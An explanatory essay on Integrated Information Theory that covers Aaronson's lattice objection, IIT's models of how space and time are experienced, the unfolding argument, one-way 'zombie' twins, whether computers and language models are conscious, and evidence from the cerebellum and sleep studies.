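Tononi objects that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replies that clear cases help fix what a word means. If a new thermometer reads lower in boiling water than in ice, we should replace the thermometer, because by "heat" we partly mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks "consciousness" similarly means something that people have and toasters lack.

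Adam McKenty, a commenter on Aaronson's second post, objected to this comparison because we can feel the heat of many objects, but each of us can feel only our own consciousness. He imagined people who could detect heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that it is hot when it is plugged in and switched on, and they might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug.

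Aaronson agreed with McKenty's point and said his own question was really about the observable correlates of consciousness, such as intelligence. This is a significant concession, because a lattice's clear lack of those correlates rules out experience only if experience never occurs without them, and the two sides disagree about that.

#### The axioms and the brain

Tononi's case for the conscious grid also rests on IIT's axioms and postulates. Aaronson is less sure of these than he is that his toaster has no experiences. He also could not find a derivation of one particular formula for Φ from the postulates, and he asks why Tononi had already revised the formula more than once if the postulates determined it uniquely.

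Tononi also cites neuroscientific evidence about the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain. It seems poorly suited to integrating information, and losing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Aaronson objects that Tononi applies a double standard, relying on the accepted view that the cerebellum is unconscious when it agrees with IIT but rejecting the equally common view that grids are unconscious when it doesn't. For all we know, Aaronson argues, the cerebellum has rich experiences that it never reports.

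Another commenter partly answered this by noting that IIT predicts which parts of the brain contribute to the experiences a person can report, and that evidence about the cerebellum tests those predictions. That seems right, but nobody can run a similar test on a lattice, because it can't report any experiences.

#### The blank wall

Tononi's most unusual argument starts from the experience of looking at an empty screen. He thinks this experience has a great deal of structure, even though it may seem empty. We are aware of countless locations, some to the left of others, some close together and some far apart. He concludes that something physical must specify all these relations, and that a grid does so whether its elements are on or off.

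Aaronson notes the obvious reply that the experience of seeing a wall doesn't show that being a wall feels like anything. He prefers the example of a rope, which we also experience as many points in definite relations. The points even have a natural order from one end to the other. Yet a line of gates has a tiny Φ, so IIT seems to imply that the line lacks the consciousness a grid would have.

### Grids and the experience of space

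Haun and Tononi developed the argument about the wall into a more detailed theory in 2019. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) summarises that theory and extends it to time.

On this account, the experience of space consists of overlapping regions of every size, which they call spots. Spots have four basic properties:

- **Reflexivity:** each spot points to itself, in the sense that it is simply there.
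- **Inclusion:** spots contain smaller spots and lie within larger ones.
- **Connection:** when two spots partly overlap, the overlap is also a spot.
- **Fusion:** two overlapping spots together make up a larger spot.

Haun and Tononi found the same pattern in a grid whose connections are equally strong in both directions. A group of neighbouring units has its cause and its effect over those same units, which corresponds to a spot that points to itself. These groups also contain one another, overlap and join up as spots do. IIT's proponents conclude that the structure of causes and effects is the experience of space, and that nothing else is needed.

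This version of the argument avoids the reply about the wall, because the grid is in the viewer's brain. Many areas towards the back of the cortex are organised like grids, and Comolatti and colleagues cite clinical and physiological evidence linking them to the experience of space. The evidence doesn't show that a grid alone on a bench would have the same experience. Perhaps those areas give us a sense of space because the rest of the brain uses them as maps, for example to guide the eyes and hands.

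IIT's proponents would reply that a map means something only to someone who already knows how to read it, whereas an experience needs no reader. It is reasonable to ask a theory to explain meaning without a reader, but a functionalist can try to do this in another way, by saying that a map has meaning for an animal when the animal uses it to get around.

#### How much would a grid experience?

If IIT is right, a grid experiences empty space. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that, on this theory, a simple grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. It is hard to say what that would mean if the grid experiences only empty space.

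Barrett and colleagues use a similar thought to defend the theory. They consider a grid whose gates are all off, and argue that its experience would be minimal despite its enormous Φ. The experience would include no objects, colours or sense of time, and would never change. They suggest describing a system's consciousness with separate numbers for its average Φ over a period, how much its experiences vary, and how complex their structure is. An idle grid would score highly only on average Φ.

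This makes the result less strange, but it also changes the theory, since *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness. It also doesn't fully answer Aaronson, because feeding the output of his network's matrix calculation back in can produce a new state at each step. The network's experiences might then vary a great deal while it did nothing useful.

It is unclear whether an idle grid would have a stream of experience. Barrett and colleagues think it would have one experience when someone first assembled it and no more until its state changed. But according to Comolatti and colleagues, a new experience occurs at every tick of the clock, and successive experiences can be identical. On their view, the grid would have a long series of identical experiences, and it is doubtful whether such a series counts as a stream.

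### Chains and the feeling of time

When someone listens to a tune, the last few notes seem to be still present but slipping away as the current one plays. Comolatti and colleagues try to explain this feeling with a chain of units that connect more strongly in one direction than in the other.

Their model is a chain of seven units, from a at the "then" end to g at the "now" end. Each unit stands for about 30 milliseconds, so the chain covers about 210 milliseconds. If only units d and g are on, the listener hears one note as happening now and another as slightly earlier.

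Causes and effects line up in a spatial grid, but in this chain they are offset. The group c, d, e and f has its cause over d, e and f, nearer to now, and its effect over c, d and e, nearer to then. According to Comolatti and colleagues, this shift makes a moment seem to point away from the present. Moments also contain one another, overlap and join up as spots do, but these relations have a direction.

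In this account, flow is part of a single experience rather than a succession of experiences. Comolatti and colleagues describe time as "a structure, not a process". A system with the right connections could therefore feel as though time were passing during a single state lasting 30 milliseconds. On this view, a feeling of flow is not enough to show that a system has one experience after another.

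#### Whether the chain needs return connections

A chain that passes signals along resembles the one-way download, which scores 0 on IIT's measure of consciousness. But only one of the model's two chains contributes to the experience.

The first chain is a delay line, which carries signals from the ear through seven units in one direction. Comolatti and colleagues place it outside the conscious system. The second chain takes its pattern of activity from the delay line but doesn't pass that pattern along. Its units connect to themselves with a strength of 0.3, to the next unit with a strength of 0.6, and to the previous unit with a strength of 0.1, so every pair of neighbours has a weak return connection.

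Comolatti and colleagues assume that this chain of seven units is part of a larger conscious system, and do not show that the units form a single conscious system by themselves. IIT requires a conscious system to be strongly connected, so a chain with only forward connections would fail, even if each unit also connected to itself. The weak backward links meet this requirement, and a return route through the rest of the larger system could meet it too.

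Barrett and colleagues call the arrangement a "directed chain", which makes it easy to miss that the direction comes from the difference in strength between the forward and backward connections. If the connections were equally strong in both directions, the chain would be a one-dimensional version of the spatial grid, and according to IIT it should produce a feeling of extension instead of flow.

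The model also gives IIT a better answer to Aaronson's rope than it had in 2014. IIT now uses the order of points along a line in its explanation of time, although the line still contributes as part of something larger.

#### How good is the match?

The seven units can form 127 different groups, and 79 of these have causes and effects that do not reduce to those of their parts. Only about a third of the 79 consist of units next to each other, and these are the ones Comolatti and colleagues match to moments in experience. The calculation also gives many separated groups a place in the structure, although Barrett and colleagues describe the theory as though such groups contributed nothing as wholes. It isn't obvious what the separated groups correspond to in our experience of time. Comolatti and colleagues say that introspection can't pick out individual elements of the structure, which may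 be true, but it makes the match harder to check.

They acknowledge that nobody knows which parts of the brain produce the feeling of flow, but they suggest areas of the cortex that deal with sound. They predict that stimulating units near the "now" end would make a sound seem to happen now, while stimulating units near the "then" end would make it seem earlier. They also predict that changing the strength of the connections would alter the feeling of flow even if the activity stayed the same. These experiments would be informative because people could report what they experienced. Success would support the account of human experience, but a rival theory in which the same chains have a function in hearing could probably explain the results too.

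### A measure of networks or a theory of consciousness?

Aaronson's objection depends on a judgement about whether the lattice is conscious. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, object instead that IIT has misidentified what Φ measures. They argue that Φ measures how effectively a network of specialised parts passes information around the whole. This property is useful to a brain, but they think IIT is wrong to identify it with consciousness. As a result, IIT has to attribute consciousness to large power grids, gene networks, some circuit boards and social networks.

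Verschure (2022) makes a similar complaint in a commentary on their article, arguing that IIT wrongly treats a measure of a network's complexity as a theory of consciousness. If so, this could explain why Φ and consciousness seem to be correlated in people. The brain may need efficient communication to do whatever produces experience, as a city needs roads to have a thriving economy, but that communication would not produce experience on its own.

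In *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022), Tononi and his co-authors reply that the critics have misrepresented the theory. They say its account of experience "has nothing to do with 'information transfer'", and that only select physical systems can be conscious. The idle grid shows why they reject the word "transfer". It passes no messages, but it can still have a high Φ because of what its units would do if someone changed their states.

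The reply answers the criticism as Merker and colleagues word it. But critics can drop the word "transfer" and still ask why we should think causal organisation is the experience, and not just something a brain needs in order to have one.

IIT's answer comes from its view of what a science of consciousness should explain. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) argue that behaviour, function and brain activity are essential tools for studying consciousness, but that science should also explain what experience is like for the person who has it. They call it a fallacy to assume that science should explain only objective properties. A functionalist can agree with all of this and still deny that a description of causes and effects within a system explains subjective properties any better than a description of what the system does.

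### Is IIT scientific?

In September 2023, a group of researchers published an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), a blog post from that month, the letter appeared during an argument about media coverage of a joint test of IIT and global workspace theory. The letter disappointed some people outside IIT, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

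The argument continued in 2025, when the critics published an article under the collective name IIT-Concerned, Tononi and others responded, and Gomez-Marin and Seth published a separate contribution. Barrett and colleagues, whose co-authors include Seth, discuss the critics' complaints that IIT implies panpsychism (the view that consciousness exists nearly everywhere) and that it could lead people to attribute moral status and rights too widely. They don't regard the panpsychism as a serious problem, because they think every theory of consciousness looks implausible when examined closely. They suggest that anyone who does find it a problem could use the term "proto-consciousness" for the simplest cases.

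"Pseudoscience" seems too strong a word for IIT, which makes predictions about human brains. Aaronson, one of its harshest critics, thought it was demonstrably wrong, but he ranked it in the top 2 per cent of mathematical theories of consciousness because most of the others were too vague to be shown wrong.

#### Why nobody has computed Φ

One obstacle is the amount of calculation. A system of 300 units can be split into two groups in about 10^90 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Aaronson suspects that even approximating Φ is infeasible in general.

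Barrett and colleagues raise a deeper problem that a faster computer would not solve. IIT's calculation has no unique answer when a system's future depends on more than its present state. Imagine a door that opens after two knocks. If we know only that the door is closed, we can't tell whether the next knock will open it, because that depends on whether someone has knocked already. We could include the number of knocks in the description of the state, but IIT has to compare descriptions at every scale, and some of them will leave out details like this. Brains have this problem under the descriptions that neuroscientists typically use.

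Continuous quantities are a further problem for IIT. The theory starts by treating all possible states as equally likely, which makes sense for a gate that is either on or off, but not for a quantity like a neuron's voltage, unless there are exact limits on the values it can take.

For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues say that researchers have only ever computed proxies for Φ in real systems, not approximations. Newton's theory gives an approximation to a rocket's path, because physicists can calculate how far wrong it might be, whereas a country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living. The measures that neuroscientists take from a brain's response to magnetic stimulation are also proxies, and so, presumably, are those used in experiments on living neurons in a dish. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which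 Φ correlated strongly (0.879) with a measure of how much new input should change the neurons' model of their surroundings.

IIT's proponents have a possible response. Kearney notes that recent versions of the theory distinguish fundamental causal events, which depend only on the present state, from their physical manifestations, which may not. He doubts this will persuade sceptics.

The problem also affects Aaronson's argument. His second premise holds for a mathematical network of ideal gates, but a physical lattice consists of transistors with continuous voltages, and Φ is no better defined for those than for neurons. Nobody can yet show that a real lattice would have a higher Φ than a real brain. Even if this problem were solved, the third premise would still be in dispute. In a talk called *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), Aaronson said that we have no independent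 "consciousness-meter" to check a theory's predictions.

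## A one-way machine that behaves as we do

A lattice of gates can be highly integrated without having a task. The opposite case is a machine that behaves exactly as a person does, but its signals only run forward, so it scores 0 under IIT for the same reason as the download. It would walk round obstacles, keep appointments and describe the taste of its coffee. It would also monitor itself to some extent, because its later stages can read the results of earlier ones. It could say it was unsure of an answer and then check it.

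If this machine has no experience, goal-directed responsiveness is not sufficient for experience. That would weaken the argument about the United States, which on Kammerer's reading depends on a certain degree of functional and behavioural complexity being sufficient for experience. If the machine does have experience, IIT and recurrent processing theory are wrong.

### Unrolling a loop

A system with feedback can have a one-way twin with the same inputs and outputs if the twin only has to match it for a fixed number of steps. A lamp with a push button shows how this works. The lamp is off at first, and each press switches it on if it is off and off if it is on.

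The ordinary lamp has two parts, a memory cell that holds the lamp's current state and an XOR gate. At each step the gate compares the memory with the button and sends the result back to the memory. Each part affects the other, so the pair scores 1 bit on the simplified cut test, the same as two units that copy each other.

The unrolled lamp has a delay line instead of a memory. The line holds the button signals from the current step and the two steps before it. Three XOR gates in a row work out the lamp's state from scratch at every step. The first gate combines the starting state with the oldest signal, the second combines that result with the next signal, and the third combines the second's result with the newest signal and sets the lamp. Nothing flows back, so the system scores 0.

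| Step | Button | Ordinary lamp | Delay line, oldest signal first | Unrolled lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | on | 0 0 1 | on |
| 2 | not pressed | on | 0 1 0 | on |
| 3 | pressed | off | 1 0 1 | off |
| 4 | not pressed | off | 0 1 0 | on (wrong) |

The lamps match for three steps. By the fourth, the first press has dropped off the end of the delay line. Adding a place and a gate would fix this, but the fifth step would need another of each.

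More complicated machines need one copy of their circuitry for each step, and each copy passes its state to the next. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers in space, so the twin can still receive its inputs and give its outputs at the same times as the original.

If steps of one millisecond capture everything relevant, matching a person for 80 years would take about 2.5 trillion copies of the brain's circuitry. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that even a few hundred milliseconds might require "supra-astronomical" resources. That seems too pessimistic for the copying method, which would need a few hundred copies. It is true of a lookup table that lists a response to every possible series of inputs. If the only input were a single button, either pressed or not at each of 300 steps, the table would have about 10^90 rows.

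According to the same work, unrolled twins tend to diverge from their originals when someone intervenes on their internal states. With the lamps, this happens because flipping the ordinary lamp's memory leaves the lamp wrong at every later step, whereas a flipped signal in the delay line disappears within three steps.

### The perfect zombie

Tononi and Koch accept that a one-way machine could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour for a limited time. They conclude that it would be a "perfect" zombie, which would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, but would experience nothing. Philosophers usually use "zombie" to mean an exact physical duplicate of a person that lacks experience. Tononi and Koch's zombie is wired differently from a person, so a materialist can accept that it is possible.

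They regard some useful networks as small-scale zombies, such as one-way networks that find faces in photographs, read postcodes or detect credit card fraud. They think behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms, but that we have to examine a machine's circuitry, and that no test of its behaviour could settle the matter. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* draws the same conclusion for any behaviour, however complex.

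The machine does have one loop, which runs through its surroundings. When it turns its head, its cameras receive a different picture, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Under IIT, this loop does not count because it lies outside the machine. Someone who thinks that experience depends on goals might object, since a system needs a loop of this kind to steer towards anything. For example, a thermostat can control a room's temperature only because the heating affects the thermostat.

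### One-way processing in human vision

Nobody has built a one-way machine that behaves just as we do without experience, but one-way processing may already guide some human behaviour unconsciously. According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, light on the retina sets off an unconscious first sweep of signals forward through the brain's visual areas. Experience begins when later areas send back signals that interact with the neurons the sweep has just activated.

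Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, describe two kinds of experiment that bear on the theory they go on to attack. In the first kind, by Vorberg and colleagues (2003), an arrow appears for about 14 milliseconds, followed by a second arrow with a gap in its middle. Participants have to report which way the second arrow points. When the interval between the arrows is short enough, they do not see the first one, but it still influences their response, which is faster if both arrows point the same way.

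The second kind of experiment tests for feedback directly. When someone sees a figure against a background, activity in the first visual area of the cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds because later areas send signals back to it. Experimenters did not find this rise when a mask hid the figure or during anaesthesia.

These results fit Lamme's theory well, but they also fit others. Under global workspace theory, for example, the feedback might matter because it strengthens a signal enough for the brain to broadcast it. The arrow experiment shows that an unseen stimulus can speed up a simple response, but this is far from showing that one-way processing could produce a conversation. The experiment also does not show on its own that the arrow's signal travelled only forward.

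*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces a further problem for the theory to a 2018 article by Lamme. Feedback occurs throughout the brain, including in circuits with no known connection to consciousness. If only some feedback produces experience, the theory needs to explain how that feedback differs from the rest.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show that feedback is what makes a system conscious. They call IIT and recurrent processing theory "causal structure theories", because both make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact. Their argument has four premises:

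1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the case of consciousness these are based on people's reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there are one-way systems with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. We can't assume in advance that some type of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what we are trying to discover.

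If supporters of causal structure theories accept that an unrolled system can be conscious, their theories are false. If they deny it, they claim a difference that no experiment could detect, and Doerig and colleagues think this puts the theories outside science.

In their example, a surgeon replaces the areas of your brain that process sound with a one-way device that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before. You still say that the drizzle is music to your ears, and you pass every hearing test. A causal structure theorist must either allow that you still hear as you did or insist that your experience has changed in a way that neither you nor anyone else could report.

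The argument also runs in the other direction. Doerig and colleagues take a one-way network and insert a device with a very high Φ, such as Aaronson's matrix circuit, followed by a one-way network that reverses the device's effect. The whole system behaves as before, but its Φ can be arbitrarily high. In a variation, they insert a circuit whose structure IIT would identify with the smell of ham, so IIT would imply that the system smells ham while it reports seeing a cat.

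Theories about functions are supposed to escape the dilemma. Doerig and colleagues sketch a one-way global workspace that makes its contents widely available without feedback. Each layer copies the contents to the next, and any other process can read them at any layer. If supporters of global workspace theory insisted that feedback itself was essential, they would face the dilemma too.

Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains have so much feedback because they have to fit into skulls and save energy, and one-way networks usually need many more neurons for the same job. Measures inspired by Φ could therefore be good indicators of consciousness in people even if consciousness is not integrated information. Tononi and Koch also think that evolution favoured integrated brains because they are useful.

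### Being and doing

IIT's proponents accept the second premise and one side of the dilemma. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, argue that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". They imagine a person looking at a single dot on a blank screen, and a machine that can point its camera at the dot as accurately as the person can point their eyes. The person also experiences an extended space full of locations, but nothing about the machine's success suggests that the machine does too.

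Their positive case is an inference to a good enough explanation. If the causal structure of a physical system can account for every aspect of an experience, they require nothing more of the system. The argument depends on how well the matches between circuits and experiences, such as the proposed match between grids and the feeling of space, hold up in people.

Schwitzgebel suggests that a stream of experience needs goal-directed organisation, whereas Albantakis and Tononi hold that goals in the full sense need consciousness. They allow that unconscious machines may display seemingly purposeful behaviour, but they say that true goals must be meaningful to the agent itself and must show up in its intrinsic causal structure. On their account, the one-way machine only appears to have goals. But this discussion defines goal-directed responsiveness by flexible behaviour alone, and by that definition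 the one-way machine has plenty of it.

#### Are all theories in the same position?

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalist theories. They use Blockhead, a robot imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which finds all its responses in a giant lookup table. Blockhead could behave just like someone whose brain has a global workspace, so if behaviour is the only admissible evidence, no experiment can show that the workspace matters.

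According to Usher and colleagues, the defenders of the argument had already answered a similar objection. They held that a lookup table also realises a global workspace, if we define the workspace functionally. This seems hard to accept, because the one-way workspace described above has contents and several processes that read them, while a table has only rows. Usher and colleagues conclude that calling the two equivalent leads back to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how something tends to behave.

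They also reject the fourth premise. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in one area of the brain and ask volunteers whether their experience changed, or try it on themselves. This test would not assume that any theory was true. A report is good evidence when it comes from a creature with a brain like ours, and Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on people before applying them to robots.

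Such an experiment would be worth doing, but the result might not decide between the theories. A pulse that disrupts feedback also changes what the brain area does. If the volunteer stopped seeing something, a functionalist could attribute this to the lost function instead of the lost feedback. Separating the two would require removing the feedback while keeping the function, as the imaginary implant does, but then the volunteer's report would stay the same.

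#### Does experience do anything?

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add a more direct objection to IIT. They argue that the theory separates consciousness from everything measurable, which leaves consciousness without causal power. In that case, we couldn't trust people's reports of their experiences. But IIT's axioms come from such reports, so accepting the theory would undermine the reasons for accepting it.

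A defender of IIT could reply that in a real person, the causal structure that the theory identifies with experience does help to produce the report. A machine with a different structure could produce the same words, but that doesn't show that the structure plays no part in a person's report, just as a forger's ability to copy your signature doesn't show that you had no part in writing your own. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that experience does nothing, but someone who has only the report still can't tell which kind of structure produced it.

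IIT's proponents must accept that a machine could argue for its own consciousness as eloquently as they do and be wrong every time. If their critics say that behaviour settles whether a system is conscious, they must accept that Blockhead is conscious. If they say instead that the internal process matters, they need evidence about what happens inside a system, and it is unclear why IIT's proponents may not use such evidence too.

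### A twin of the same size

The unrolled lamp is larger than the original, and an unrolled brain would be vastly larger, so Φ might measure a real difference in efficiency between the twins. Hanson and Walker (2019) removed this difference in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* by finding twins with the same number of parts.

Hanson and Walker's smallest example has two units, each on (1) or off (0). In the original system, the first unit is an AND gate, which comes on if both units were on, and the second is an OR gate, which comes on if at least one was. Each unit affects the other, and they report that Φ is above 0 in every state. In the twin, the first unit copies its own previous state, and the second is an OR gate that reads both units. Signals pass from the first unit to the second but never back, so Φ is 0.

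| Original (AND, OR) | Matching step in the twin (COPY, OR) |
|---|---|
| 00 → 00 | 00 → 00 |
| 01 → 01 | 11 → 11 |
| 10 → 01 | 10 → 11 |
| 11 → 11 | 01 → 01 |

In both systems, three states stay as they are and the fourth changes into one of those three. The systems differ only in their labels, so swapping 01 and 11 turns one column into the other. Hanson and Walker do the same for a system of three gates and eight states. They conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same result for any two systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern, which Φ does not do.

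The result is limited, partly because Hanson and Walker let a unit in a one-way system read its own past state, which the unrolled lamp's parts never do. By this definition, even the ordinary lamp would count as one-way if we described its gate and memory as a single unit. The method also requires considerable symmetry in the pattern of states. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that some eight-state computations can't run on three units without feedback, and nobody has shown that a brain has a one-way equivalent of the same size.

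The examples also have no inputs apart from the passage of time, and nothing uses their outputs. If we connected a lamp to the first unit of each machine, it would be lit in the original's state 11 but dark in the twin's matching state, 01. The twin would need an extra part to translate its states before it behaved the same way.

IIT's proponents can also deny that the labels are arbitrary. Each digit represents whether a physical unit is on or off, so exchanging the labels means building a different circuit with different causes and effects. Hanson and Walker acknowledge this view, but they see no way to test whether the circuits differ in experience. The unfolding argument's dilemma therefore arises again, except that IIT's proponents can no longer point to a difference in size between the systems.

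### Digital computers

An ordinary computer contains plenty of feedback, so it is not a one-way machine. IIT still implies that it has almost no experience, because its hardware would probably break up into many tiny systems. Tononi and Koch say this would be true even if the computer simulated every neuron and synapse in a person's brain. They compare the simulation to a computer model of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. Only the hardware has real causal power, so the choice of software makes no difference.

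Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to that of a natural brain.

The comparison with a star doesn't settle whether a simulated brain would have experiences. Although a simulated star has no gravity, a simulated calculator does give the right answers. The question depends on whether experience is more like gravity or more like arithmetic, which functionalists and IIT's proponents disagree about.

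#### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) challenges IIT with a version of a thought experiment that Chalmers made popular. Tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge and replace his neurons one at a time. Each robot sends its neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. As the robots replace more neurons, the connections between those neurons also move into the computer, until the whole brain is software, with no change in Tononi's behaviour at any point.

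Shanahan considers whether Tononi's consciousness might vanish suddenly at some point, fade gradually, or persist throughout. He takes IIT to imply that it fades. Functionalism implies that it persists, because the causal organisation that matters for the mind remains.

At the end, someone shows the resulting "Twin Tononi" a scan of his inactive brain. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his opposition to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would choose the last, since he would be as certain of his own consciousness as the original Tononi is. IIT's proponents would have to tell him he was wrong.

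Shanahan then imagines someone offering Tononi $10,000 to undergo the procedure, be tortured while he is a simulation, and return to his biological brain with no memory of it. If IIT is right, nobody would feel any pain, so Tononi should take the money. Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter of the theory would accept.

He may be right, but refusing the offer would show only that the supporter was not completely certain, since even a small chance of being tortured is a good reason to turn down $10,000. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Nobody measures the Φ of their own brain before saying that they are conscious, and the original and the twin say it because of matching chains of causes. He asks why the original's claim should then count as knowledge and the twin's as a mistake. IIT's proponents could say that the original knows it by having the experience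 and not by any process that leads to the words, but the twin would say the same.

Shanahan does not conclude that functionalism is true. He thinks we should judge theories of consciousness by how well they work in science and everyday life, and wait until we have lived with human-level machines before deciding how to regard them.

Functionalists also need to specify what a simulation has to preserve. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a version of functionalism based only on which outputs follow which inputs from one that also takes into account how the system produces those outputs. Both versions imply that the neuron-by-neuron simulation is conscious if the person was, but only the first implies the same about Blockhead.

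#### Language models

Language models read their own output, which raises the question of whether this counts as feedback. A typical model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. While it computes a token, signals pass only forward through its layers. The model then adds the token to the text and reads it at the next step, so its last layer influences its first, but only through the token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most about 17 bits. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) studies recursion that researchers induce by prompting, and distinguishes it from recurrent feedback in a network's architecture. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, recurrent processing theory would require an AI system to have the right type of top-down connections, through which it influences its own processing layers.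 Rereading a token seems a poor match for this, though it is a loop in the same sense as the one-way machine's loop through its surroundings. The question hardly matters for IIT, which applies to the chips rather than the text.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies a form of the unfolding argument to these models. While a model's connections stay fixed, a one-way network with a single hidden layer could give all the same outputs, and so could a lookup table. The argument is that a theory can't imply that the model is conscious unless it specifies what important property is lost between the model and the table. A functionalist could answer that the model's method of producing its outputs is lost, as a person's method is with Blockhead. According to the paper's subtitle, consciousness requires continual learning, which a fixed model lacks. But a system that learns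 can still be unrolled over a limited period. A large enough table could list a person's responses to every possible series of inputs in a day, including responses that depend on what the person had learned earlier that day.

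## The cerebellum and the sleeping cortex

Some tissue in the human brain processes a great deal of information and helps control behaviour, apparently without experience. The cerebellum seems to do this all the time. The cortex supports experience when we are awake, but remains active without it during dreamless sleep, under general anaesthesia and in some seizures. These cases have an advantage over lattices and unrolled machines because the people involved can tell us, at the time or afterwards, what they felt.

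### The cerebellum

The cerebellum lies at the back of the skull, beneath the cortex. Tononi and Koch put its share at 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80 per cent. It helps to coordinate movement, and its main circuit runs as follows:

1. Mossy fibres bring in signals about planned movements and the position of the body.
2. These fibres excite granule cells, tiny neurons that make up nearly all of the 69 billion. Each has only about four inputs.
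3. Each granule cell sends out a long, thin fibre that runs parallel to its neighbours and contacts hundreds of Purkinje cells.
4. Each Purkinje cell combines signals from more than 100,000 of these fibres and inhibits neurons deep in the cerebellum, which send the result to the rest of the brain.
5. A separate climbing fibre connects to each Purkinje cell. On the standard account it signals errors in movement, and these signals gradually change how the Purkinje cell responds.

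The cerebellum repeats this circuit many times side by side. Granule cells do not excite one another, and neither do Purkinje cells, so distant patches have little direct influence on each other. Apart from some local feedback and the cerebellum's part in long loops through the cortex, this resembles the download's parallel lines, where cutting one group off from the rest loses nothing. IIT's proponents would therefore expect the cerebellum to break up into many small systems with low scores, though nobody has calculated those scores.

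The cerebellum has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, while the cortex has about 16 billion. If the number of neurons were enough for a stream of experience, the cerebellum should be a stronger candidate than the cortex. But the cerebellum need not carry 80 per cent of the brain's information, because its granule cells fire rarely and many share the same inputs.

The cerebellum is also a problem for the view that goal-directed control is sufficient for experience. When someone reaches for a cup, the cerebellum helps adjust the force and timing of the movement so that the hand lands in the right place. This is organisation "in the service of" goal-directed responsiveness, in Schwitzgebel's phrase, and its error signals provide a modest kind of self-monitoring.

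A defender of the goal condition could reply that the cerebellum has no goals of its own. Other parts of the brain select the cup, and the cerebellum makes the reach accurate. This reply seems fair. The cerebellum is then evidence against the idea that contributing to goal-directed control is enough for consciousness, but it is not evidence about complete systems that select their goals, or about whether goals are necessary.

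#### People without a cerebellum

The main evidence that the cerebellum is not needed for experience comes from patients who have lost part or nearly all of it to a stroke or other injury. According to Tononi and Koch, these patients walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but they do not complain of any loss of consciousness.

In rare cases, a person is born without a cerebellum. Every well-studied case involved problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with thinking, such as delayed language and poor results at school. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, uses the term "neuromyth" for the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that such people are entirely normal. The evidence is also limited. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a case study, notes that the condition has a high death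 rate, that most patients have some remnants of cerebellar tissue, and that findings about their behaviour are few and inconsistent.

The cerebellum therefore does more than control movement, and losing it may well change what a person's experiences are like. The loss doesn't seem to end experience, since these patients wake up, recognise people and answer questions. But the absence of complaints is a crude measure, because someone might not notice that their experience had become slightly poorer. In people born without a cerebellum, other parts of the brain have also had a lifetime to compensate.

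The evidence from these patients supports the conclusion that a person can have a stream of experience with little or no help from the cerebellum, which normally contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons. It cannot establish whether a healthy cerebellum has a separate experience of its own, a possibility Aaronson raised against Tononi.

### The same cortex awake and unconscious

The cerebellum and the cortex differ in their cells, connections and functions, and any of these differences might explain why only one of them seems to support experience. Comparing the same cortex awake and asleep removes most of these differences, because the neurons and nearly all their connections stay the same when a person falls asleep.

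In 2005, the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini and his colleagues tested how well one part of the cortex affects the rest during wakefulness and during non-REM sleep, the stages of sleep in which people are least likely to report experiences if woken. As six healthy people went from one state to the other, the researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes neurons beneath the coil fire. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response.

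In the waking brain, the pulse set off a series of fast waves that travelled to distant areas. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review, describes how this response changes as people fall asleep. In light sleep, the response during the first 50 milliseconds grows stronger, but the later waves shrink. In deep sleep, the first response nearly doubles in size and is followed by a single large slow wave that peaks after about 150 milliseconds. This wave either stays near the coil or spreads over much of the cortex, depending on where the pulse lands.

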